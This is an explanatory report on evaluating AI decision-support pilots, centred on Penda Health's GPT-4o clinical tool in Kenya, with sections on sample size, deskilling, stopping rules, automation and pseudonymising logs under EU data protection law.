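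A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. During the induction period, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. This suggests the push in March mattered, though the technical repairs may have helped too.

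Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement makes the results noisier but does not obviously favor either group.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. A clinician who asked the right questions but did not write down the answers could therefore seem to have made an error. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where fuller notes would be expected to help most.

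The same doubt applies to the evidence that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check of some part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. They may also have learned to write notes that would pass the software's checks.

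When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Chance could easily explain this difference, and only about 38% of patients answered.

### The trial of 2025

Researchers in Kenya and at the University of Birmingham then worked with Penda staff to test whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help in developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

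The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

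Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and they were about 8% higher with the tool (an *odds ratio* of about 1.08). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds were 23% lower with the tool (an odds ratio of 0.77).

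Raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the groups contain different mixtures of patients. In the following invented example, the tool reduces failures by 20% in both clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Clinic B | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

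The tool still looks harmful in the last row because most of its patients come from Clinic A, where treatment fails more often whichever clinician the patient sees. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. Adjusting for clinic removes the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The two groups in the Kenyan trial had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The trial assigned clinicians by lottery but apparently didn't balance the groups within each clinic, which the first study did. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the uneven mix would explain why the raw figures look worse for the tool.

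The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with odds of failure between 45% lower and 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily mistake that for a fall in the number of failures, which was slightly higher with the tool.

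The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The trial found no sign that the tool was dangerous. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it went to hospital or died, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few cases, the trial could not rule out rare harms.

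### A thousand red alerts

The panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%. They were neutral about 4.0% and considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They then judged whether the clinician had been justified in following the advice or departing from it:

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Panel considered it justified |
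|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

Clinicians overrode at least part of the advice in 805 cases, and the panel considered only 104 of those overrides (13%) justified. The panel thought that most of the advice was good and that clinicians were failing to use it. By contrast, reviewers approved most of the overrides they examined in the American primary care practices and the Riyadh hospitals discussed earlier.

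That conclusion may be too harsh on the clinicians. The panel worked from records, while the clinician may have known that the patient could not pay for a test. Reviewers who have just rated advice as sound may also hesitate to approve of a clinician who ignored it. Some correct advice is unimportant, and a clinician may lose nothing by skipping it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the recommendations are seldom wrong but help only about half the time.

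The large number of partly followed alerts is the most useful result for Penda. Clinicians had evidently read these alerts and accepted some of the advice, so making the alerts more visible would not solve the problem. Penda would need to know which parts they left out. If they usually changed the prescription but skipped a follow-up test, for example, the cause might be the price of the test or the patient's hurry to leave.

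A review of red alerts also leaves out the errors that the software missed. In the first study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the software's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours distinguished better care from worse, but a clinician who took green as proof that the treatment was right would often have been wrong by the physicians' standard.

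### Why better notes may not produce a visible gain in health

The trial confirmed that the tool improved the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher with the tool for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But several decisions did not measurably change. Feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, which could mean no antibiotic, in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians started treatment for 17% of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure when they had the tool and 24% when they did not. Both differences could be due to chance because the groups were small, but neither result suggests a large improvement in care.

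One explanation is that the tool improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did. Penda could test this with records that clinicians do not write, such as the pharmacy's list of medicines handed out. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which suggests that some decisions did change. The language model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

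The other explanation is that care improved but the trial could not detect the effect on health. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A patient with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic has received poor treatment but will usually recover anyway.

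In the first study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. In the trial, treatment failed for about 20 patients per 1,000, and the researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of that rate, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000. For the tool to achieve that, roughly one in seven of the prevented errors would otherwise have had to cause a failure within two weeks. If only one in 50 did, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer than treatment failures, would take more than 100,000 patients.

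Some benefits also appear too late for a 14-day follow-up to record. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might have recovered from his cold within two weeks and been counted as a success.

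Patients' behaviour can make good care look bad. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a tool that reduces needless antibiotic prescribing could send more patients to competitors, and a pilot that counted those visits as failures would rate the tool worse for improving prescribing.

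The trial's design may also have hidden part of any benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial began only four days after the first study ended, so any clinicians who lost the tool in between may have kept good habits they had learned from it. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less room for improvement than at a clinic with weaker supervision.

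### What a newer model might change

Both studies used GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the models of late 2026. Penda chose it partly for its speed, since models that reasoned for longer would have given their advice too late. A newer model could probably catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green. In one incident during the first study, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative to a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

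Better advice would not necessarily change what clinicians do with it. The panel already considered 92% of the advice in red alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed less than a fifth of it in full. A newer model might also issue more warnings, or different ones, and clinicians might then read them less carefully. Penda can switch models easily because its tool consists mainly of written instructions to a general-purpose model. Before switching, it could run both models on the same visits for a few weeks and compare their warnings, without showing clinicians the new ones.

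## How long should a pilot run, and when should it be widened or withdrawn?

Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the Kenyan trial, so nearly 10,000 patients were too few to show whether the tool helped. Before a pilot, an organisation can work out how many cases it will need, which depends mainly on how common the bad outcome is and how small an improvement it wants to detect.

Suppose 2.0% of cases end badly without the advice, and a fall to 1.6% would make the software worth having. The organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting that fall if it is real (the test's *power*), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the software has no effect. The number of cases needed in each arm is then roughly

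*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the rates of bad outcomes without and with the advice, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here that is 7.84 × 0.0353 / 0.000016, or about 17,300 cases per arm. With only 1,000 per arm, the organisation could count on noticing a change for the worse only if the rate of bad outcomes more than doubled.

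The formula assumes that cases are independent. This assumption fails if a lottery assigns the tool to clinicians rather than to single cases, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The organisation then has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per clinician and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With 90 cases per clinician and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89, so each arm needs about 32,700 cases from about 360 clinicians.

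Running the pilot for longer is a poor substitute for recruiting more clinicians. No matter how many patients they see, *k* clinicians provide less information than *k*/*ρ* independent cases would. With 50 clinicians per arm, the limit is 5,000, so the pilot can't reach 17,300 however long it runs. A small organisation can pool its pilot with others or measure a more common outcome. For example, detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 independent cases per arm.

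### How people change as they use the tool

A pilot also has to last until staff have settled into using the software. They may learn when to trust its advice, but automation bias may also grow as they see it proved right, and alert fatigue as they see it proved wrong. In a survey of 124 endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) in the US veterans' health network, half thought their AI tool raised too many false alarms and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

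Few trials could have detected such changes. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 trials dealt with them, that three-quarters took place in artificial settings, and that the median number of decisions per person was 28. They propose measuring four effects, each by comparing groups of staff at the same point in time. Let *N* be the average result for staff who have never had the tool, *F* for staff using it for the first time, *A* for staff who have had it all along, and *W* for staff who had it until now and have just lost it. In the invented example below, the result is the percentage of correct decisions in the sixth month, with *N* = 80, *F* = 86, *A* = 83 and *W* = 77.

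| Effect | Definition | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (*τ*) | *A* − *N* | Using the tool for every decision instead of none | +3 |
| Immediate (*δ*) | *F* − *N* | Using it for the first time | +6 |
| Habituation (*Δ*) | *A* − *F* | Being used to it | −3 |
| Skilling (*λ*) | *W* − *N* | Having had it and lost it | −3 |

The global effect is the sum of the next two effects, *τ* = *δ* + *Δ*. In the example, the tool helps at first, but half the benefit wears off. Evaluators who measured only the global effect would find the tool modestly useful and miss the chance to improve it.

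Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing staff to find out why the benefit faded, which the numbers do not show. The override log can also help. Staff who increasingly accept wrong advice are relying on the tool too much, while staff who increasingly reject right advice have probably stopped reading it. If the pilot instead shows early harm and later benefit, the organisation can let staff practise on invented files before they use the tool on real ones.

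To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge*, which assigns staff by lottery to different schedules. Some staff always have the tool, some never do, some start without it and receive it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. From the second period onwards, each of the four situations includes some staff.

The design needs many people because it divides them among many schedules. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 or more decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than a case-by-case lottery if habits changed strongly, and more than 3,600 if they changed weakly. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. A smaller organisation could give the tool to a random half of its staff and withdraw it from some of them near the end, which would at least provide an estimate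 of the skilling effect.

### Why a case-by-case lottery can mislead

About a fifth of the trials in the review randomised single decisions, as the Dane County court did, so the same person decided some cases with advice and others without it. This avoids most of the clustering problem, but people who use the tool for only some cases don't become as used to it as they would after a full launch.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error in a simple model of automation bias. Let *p* be the share of cases with advice, *μ* the share of recommendations that are right, and *β* the amount by which constant use raises the chance that someone follows the advice. In a long trial, the estimated effect differs from the true global effect by −(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*. If *p* is 0.5, *μ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points. In a similar model of alert fatigue,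 the trial overstates the benefit, because people see fewer bad alerts during the trial than they would after launch.

In the model, more automation bias makes a tool more beneficial because people are as likely to agree with wrong advice as with right advice, so deferring to good software can only improve their decisions. Where staff know things the software doesn't, growing deference could suppress their best overrides, and a case-by-case trial might then miss a harm instead of a benefit.

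A second problem is that the people deciding cases without advice have been using the tool on other cases. If that has made them worse at working unaided, the comparison group no longer shows how they worked before they had the tool. Researchers who checked the Dane County data for carry-over from one case to the next found none, but according to Wang and Baiocchi, they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

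### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland who were looking for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and a lottery then decided which days it was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures.

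Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was about 3 points higher than without AI in the second period, but about 3 points lower than in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomised trials of these tools overstate the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working alone.

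Other explanations are possible. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, says doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

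The lower rate on AI days gives some support to these doubts. A heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would have reduced detection on all days, so a loss of skill would explain less of the drop. But doctors who had come to rely on the AI might also have searched less carefully when it was on, so the figures are consistent with both explanations. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the average number found per patient hardly changed.

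In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials. The reply was published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills through AI.

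### Does withdrawal restore the earlier state?

A pilot is fully reversible only if staff work as well after the organisation withdraws the software as they did before. A Norwegian trial tested this more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. They counted the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

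| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that any such decline may fade once the AI is removed. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, so he is well placed to compare them.

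The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The researchers planned for an 87% chance of detecting a 5-point change, but by the formula above, that holds only for both groups together. With the planned numbers, the chance for either group alone was about 60%. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice between the first and third phases, which could have hidden a loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single centre, but the same difficulty applies to that result.

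*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a much simpler task. Members of the public solved 11 fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then three more without it. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but participants chose how to use the chatbot rather than being assigned. They could not have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, so they had probably missed some practice or lost patience. We can't infer much from either about a doctor with decades of experience.

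An organisation can check whether its own staff are losing skill by measuring their unaided work before the launch and regularly afterwards. To detect a fall as large as the Polish one, it would need about 820 unaided cases from each period, and more if a few people handled most of them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Loss of practice becomes dangerous if nobody can do the work when the AI fails, but they don't consider every loss harmful, since a doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths may spend more on examining the whole bowel.

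### Stopping rules

The organisation should write its stopping rules before the pilot starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Some events justify a pause without statistics, such as advice that appears in the wrong person's file, or a death after advice that reviewers consider plainly wrong. For more common harms, the organisation should set a numerical threshold, such as pausing if bad outcomes in the group with advice exceed those in the comparison group by a stated amount. A pause is much less disruptive than ending the pilot, so weaker evidence is enough to justify one.

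Outcomes may arrive too late for such a rule to protect many people. If an office makes 500 decisions a month and learns the results after six months, 3,000 people will have gone through the pilot before the first results come in. The office can start with fewer cases and set limits on signals that arrive sooner, such as missing data, complaints or a sudden change in the override rate.

Limits for separate groups need particular care. If an office tests ten independent groups at the 5% level and the software harms none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. But with 200 people from a small group in each arm, eight bad outcomes against four could easily be chance, even though the rate has doubled. The office can have someone review every bad outcome in its smallest groups instead of waiting for a significant result. It also has to decide in advance how large a difference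 it will tolerate, so that it doesn't demand certainty, as Amsterdam did.

One named person, or a deputy in their absence, should have the power to stop the pilot at once. This person needs direct access to the results and should not work for the supplier or depend on the project's success. If only a committee that meets monthly can stop the pilot, people may receive harmful advice for another four weeks.

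That person will hesitate to withdraw the software if nobody knows whether the old process still works. The organisation should therefore rehearse the withdrawal by switching the software off for a day and timing the work. If a case takes 12 minutes with the software and 20 without it, an office with 600 cases will need another 80 staff hours each week after a withdrawal. The plan also has to cover cases in which staff have seen the advice but not yet decided, and past decisions that a fault may have affected. The office can use the log to find and review those past decisions.

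### Looking at the results more than once

An organisation that watches for harm has to check the results repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of being misled. If the software has no effect and analysts test for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten tests instead of five, it is about 19%. Five tests on entirely new cases would give a 23% chance, but here each test includes all the earlier cases, so the results tend to agree.

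Statisticians correct for this with *sequential boundaries*, which make each test stricter so that the overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Pocock's method uses a level of about 1.6% for all five tests. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts extremely strict and then relaxes, with levels of about 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.8%, 2.3% and 4.1%. To keep 80% power, a pilot with five tests must plan for about 23% more cases than a pilot with one test under Pocock's method, and about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's.

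The choice of stopping boundary matters most at the beginning. Suppose that at the first look there are 1,000 cases in each arm, with 20 bad outcomes in the comparison group. An uncorrected test would signal harm at 35 bad outcomes in the arm with advice, Pocock's boundary at 39, and O'Brien and Fleming's only at about 60. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is sensible for declaring early that software works, because early successes often shrink, but it is a poor standard for harm because bad outcomes would have to be about three times as common as in the comparison group before the pilot stopped.

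An organisation can use a less strict test for pausing a pilot than for making a permanent decision. It might even pause the pilot whenever the uncorrected 5% test indicates harm. Half of the false alarms would point to a benefit and so wouldn't trigger a pause, which means the chance of a needless pause over five looks would be about 7%. Permanent decisions should use the test corrected for repeated looks.

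### When to widen the pilot

Before the pilot starts, the organisation should decide how much worse outcomes could be before it would reject the software, and it should expand only if the data rule out a change that large. Finding no significant harm is not enough, because a pilot that is too small will nearly always produce that result. The Kenyan tool might qualify for expansion even though the trial did not establish a benefit, because the plausible range ended at one additional failure per 1,000 patients. The organisation would still need to decide whether a tool that may have no effect is worth its cost.

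The effect should also have stopped changing before the pilot is widened. If the benefit was 6 points in the second month, 4 in the fourth and 2 in the sixth, the average of 4 is a bad forecast for the second year. The organisation needs to continue the pilot until the benefit levels off or it has found and fixed the cause of the decline. It should also have rehearsed the withdrawal. Each new office should begin with a short silent trial, since its data and cases may differ from those at the first site.

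Results can still deteriorate after the expansion. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues distinguish between monitoring how the software performs, monitoring whether patients still seem to benefit, and running trials to establish what the software causes. They propose a protocol that specifies in advance which warning signs from monitoring should lead to a new trial. Withholding the software's advice in a small random share of cases would make those signs much easier to interpret.

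### From advice to automatic action

Even if staff accept nearly every recommendation, managers can't conclude that the software could act alone, because the advisory stage measures only how well people decide with its help. To compare that with how well the software would decide alone, the organisation needs a random sample of cases in which staff decide before seeing the advice, and outcomes or independent reviews for the cases where they and the software disagree. Automatic action makes sense only for kinds of cases in which human review no longer improves the decisions.

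Even there, the organisation should automate only actions it can fully reverse, and preferably those that favour the person concerned. A benefits office might follow WISeR's rule and let software approve applications but not refuse them. A wrong approval can still do harm, for example if the office later demands the money back, so the office also has to decide who pays for the software's mistakes.

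The evidence has to cover rare errors, because no reviewer will catch them once decisions are automatic. If reviewers check *n* random cases and find no serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one case in 1,000, they would have to check 3,000 cases without finding any. Even at that rate, 100,000 automatic decisions a year could seriously harm 100 people.

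Once the software acts alone, staff can no longer expose its faults by overriding it, and they lose practice on the cases it handles. The organisation should therefore keep sending a random share of those cases to people who do not see the software's answer. Their decisions provide a comparison group, and the work keeps them able to take over if the organisation has to switch the software off.

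## How can the logs be protected and still be used?

To find rare harms or a fading benefit, an organisation needs detailed records that stay linked to the same people until the last outcomes arrive, which may take years. But data protection principles favour recording few facts about people and deleting them soon. No arrangement fully satisfies both aims, because most measures that make a log safer also remove information an evaluator could use.

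### Whose data the log holds

An override log at a benefits office records applicants' wages and debts, details about other members of their households, and what each caseworker decided and how long they took. In child protection, the log may cover parents, siblings and the teacher or neighbour who made the report. Some of these people don't know the log exists. As Grimon and Mills explain, families in Colorado often never learn that someone reported them if staff decide not to investigate, so they are unlikely to ask for a correction.

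These people can still be recognised after their names are removed. Suppose an office has 10,000 applicants and keeps only their year of birth (60 possibilities), postal district (50) and household size (5), which gives 15,000 combinations. If applicants were spread evenly, about half would be the only person with their combination. Real applicants cluster, so fewer would be unique, but every additional field singles out more of them. Staff can be identified in the same way. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of an office where many people work in finance and many leave after 8 pm, but perhaps only one person does both. Exact times are especially revealing. A decision made at 09:17:05 on 4 May is probably the only one in the log with that time, and anyone who holds an email sent at that moment can match the two.

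People who have permission to use the data can also do harm with them. A housing office might ask for the benefits office's risk scores to help it choose tenants, although a high score meant only that someone should check a wage. If a thief copies the log, applicants can't change their history of fraud suspicions as they could a password.

Courts may order an organisation to disclose the log, and disclosure is sometimes in the public interest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, learned about many of the delays in Medicare's WISeR pilot by suing for records. But a lawyer who needs one client's file may receive other people's too, and staff who expect disclosure may write their reasons with a future trial in mind. Managers can also use the log to monitor individual staff.

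### Recording less

The office can first drop any field it doesn't need to answer a specific question. It can also give analysts a less detailed copy of the logs. They seldom need a date of birth if they have an age band, and they can study rushed decisions from entries like "decided 6 minutes after opening" without knowing the time of day.

Leaving some personal facts out of the records makes it impossible to detect harm. Amsterdam kept nationality out of its Smart Check model, but it discovered the model's bias against migrants only because it could still compare results by nationality. An office can store such facts apart from the log and join the two only for planned bias checks.

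Free text is hard to anonymise. A caseworker might write that a boy's father has been drinking since he lost his job at the bakery, which identifies the family to neighbours without naming anyone. Replacing the sentence with a code such as "new information from a relative" avoids this but loses details that the codes don't cover. Grimon and Mills found from anonymised notes of team discussions that the risk score had changed what staff talked about. A list of codes written before the trial would probably have missed this. If the office asks for full explanations in only a small random sample of cases, someone can code them within a month and then delete the text.

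### Why a plain hash is a poor disguise

*Pseudonymisation* replaces identities with codes that can be linked to a person only by using information kept separately. Analysts can then follow one applicant through several decisions without knowing who that person is.

If the codes are made by hashing each person's identity number, an attacker can recover the numbers. A hash function can't be run backwards, but it always turns the same number into the same code, so the attacker can hash every possible number and look up each code in the resulting list. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second finishes in 100 seconds. Many identity numbers include a check digit, which cuts the work about tenfold. Adding the same random text to every number before hashing doesn't help if the text is stored with the log, because the attacker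 can add it too.

A *keyed* hash mixes in a long secret number, the key. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Anyone who has the key can still build the same list in 100 seconds, so a separate party with no access to the log should hold it. The office can also use a different key for each outside recipient, so that two recipients can't combine their data by matching codes.

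Even a perfect code hides only the identity number, leaving the person's age, district and household size in the record. Destroying the key at the end of the pilot makes people harder to trace, but it also prevents anyone from adding later outcomes to their cases.

### Linking outcomes held elsewhere

The most important outcome is often recorded in another organisation's files. Grimon and Mills could detect the fall in children's injuries only by linking statewide hospital records to child-protection data, and they obtained the hospital records in a limited or de-identified form.

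Two organisations can link their data through a third party without showing each other their files. Each sends a linkage unit a list of identity numbers with its own case codes, but no decisions or diagnoses. The unit works out which entries belong to the same person and assigns that person a new study code. It tells each organisation which study code goes with which of its cases, and the organisations send their records to the researchers under those codes. Each party then sees only part of the data:

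| | Identities | Recommendations and decisions | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-protection agency | Its own families | Yes | No |
| Hospitals | Their own patients | No | Yes |
| Linkage unit | Both lists | No | No |
| Researchers | No | Yes, under study codes | Yes, under study codes |

The unit has to give a study code to everyone on either list, including people who appear on only one. If only matched people received a code, the agency would learn which of its families had been to hospital. The unit still learns who is on the child-protection list, which is sensitive even without any details.

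Linkage also introduces errors. If the unit misses a match because of a misspelt name, the researchers will see no hospital admission and may assume the child stayed healthy. Suppose 10% of children in each of two groups go to hospital, and the unit finds 95% of the matches in one group but only 80% in the other, whose names have several common spellings. The recorded rates will be 9.5% and 8%, so the second group will appear healthier. Missed matches distort a randomised trial less, because they should be about equally common in both arms. If the unit finds 90% of the matches in each arm, true rates of 10% and 8% will appear as 9% and 7.2%, which is still a reduction of a fifth.

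### Are coded records still personal data?

An office that sends coded records to outside researchers needs to know whether the records still count as personal data, because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about this.

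According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no realistic way of finding out who the people are, the data may be anonymous for that recipient while remaining personal for the sender. But the sender's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, and depends on whether the sender can identify them. The SRB therefore had to tell people about the transfer even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone. The court set aside the lower court's judgment, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back.

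The court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, with no need to examine its content or purpose. By the same reasoning, a caseworker's typed explanation for an override is probably data about the caseworker as well as the applicant.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), interprets the ruling in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Much depends on who decides what happens to the data. If a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute that sets its own aims, whether the data are personal for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify patients. If an agency analyses records on a client's behalf, it depends on whether the client can identify people. A consultancy that an office hires to evaluate its pilot will therefore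 usually be handling personal data, however good the codes are.

The guidelines also say that a contract forbidding researchers to identify people can only supplement technical protection. It is not equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. If some people in a dataset remain identifiable, even 10 out of 10,000 applicants, the organisation has to treat the whole set as personal data unless it handles their records separately.

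This guidance may still change, as the EDPB adopted it in July 2026 as a draft and took comments until 30 October. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) are also still a consultation draft, and it plans a final version in its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026). That draft, published eight months before the ruling, treats coded data as personal if additional information could connect them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the court's view that the same data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient, so the final version will probably have to address this.

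The law may also change. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, would have written parts of the ruling into the definition of personal data. The EDPB opposed this, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until this is settled, it is safer for an office to treat a coded log as personal data and to tell applicants at the start who will receive it.

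### Who gets in, and when the data go

With *role-based access*, people see only what their job requires. A caseworker can open their own cases, an analyst can open coded records, and the software's supplier receives error reports with no applicant information. The person who can stop the pilot sees exact totals and can open a single file after a serious incident.

Access rules don't stop people from misusing what they are allowed to see. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes criminals, rogue employees, neighbours and investigative journalists. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. The office should record who opens which file and have someone outside the team check those records. In a small office, one person may have to fill two roles, which in practice removes the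 separation between them.

Different parts of the log can have different deletion dates. The office might delete free text after coding it, exact times after checking the order of events, and the link to people's identities after the last planned follow-up. It also has to delete the same data from backups and analysts' own copies.

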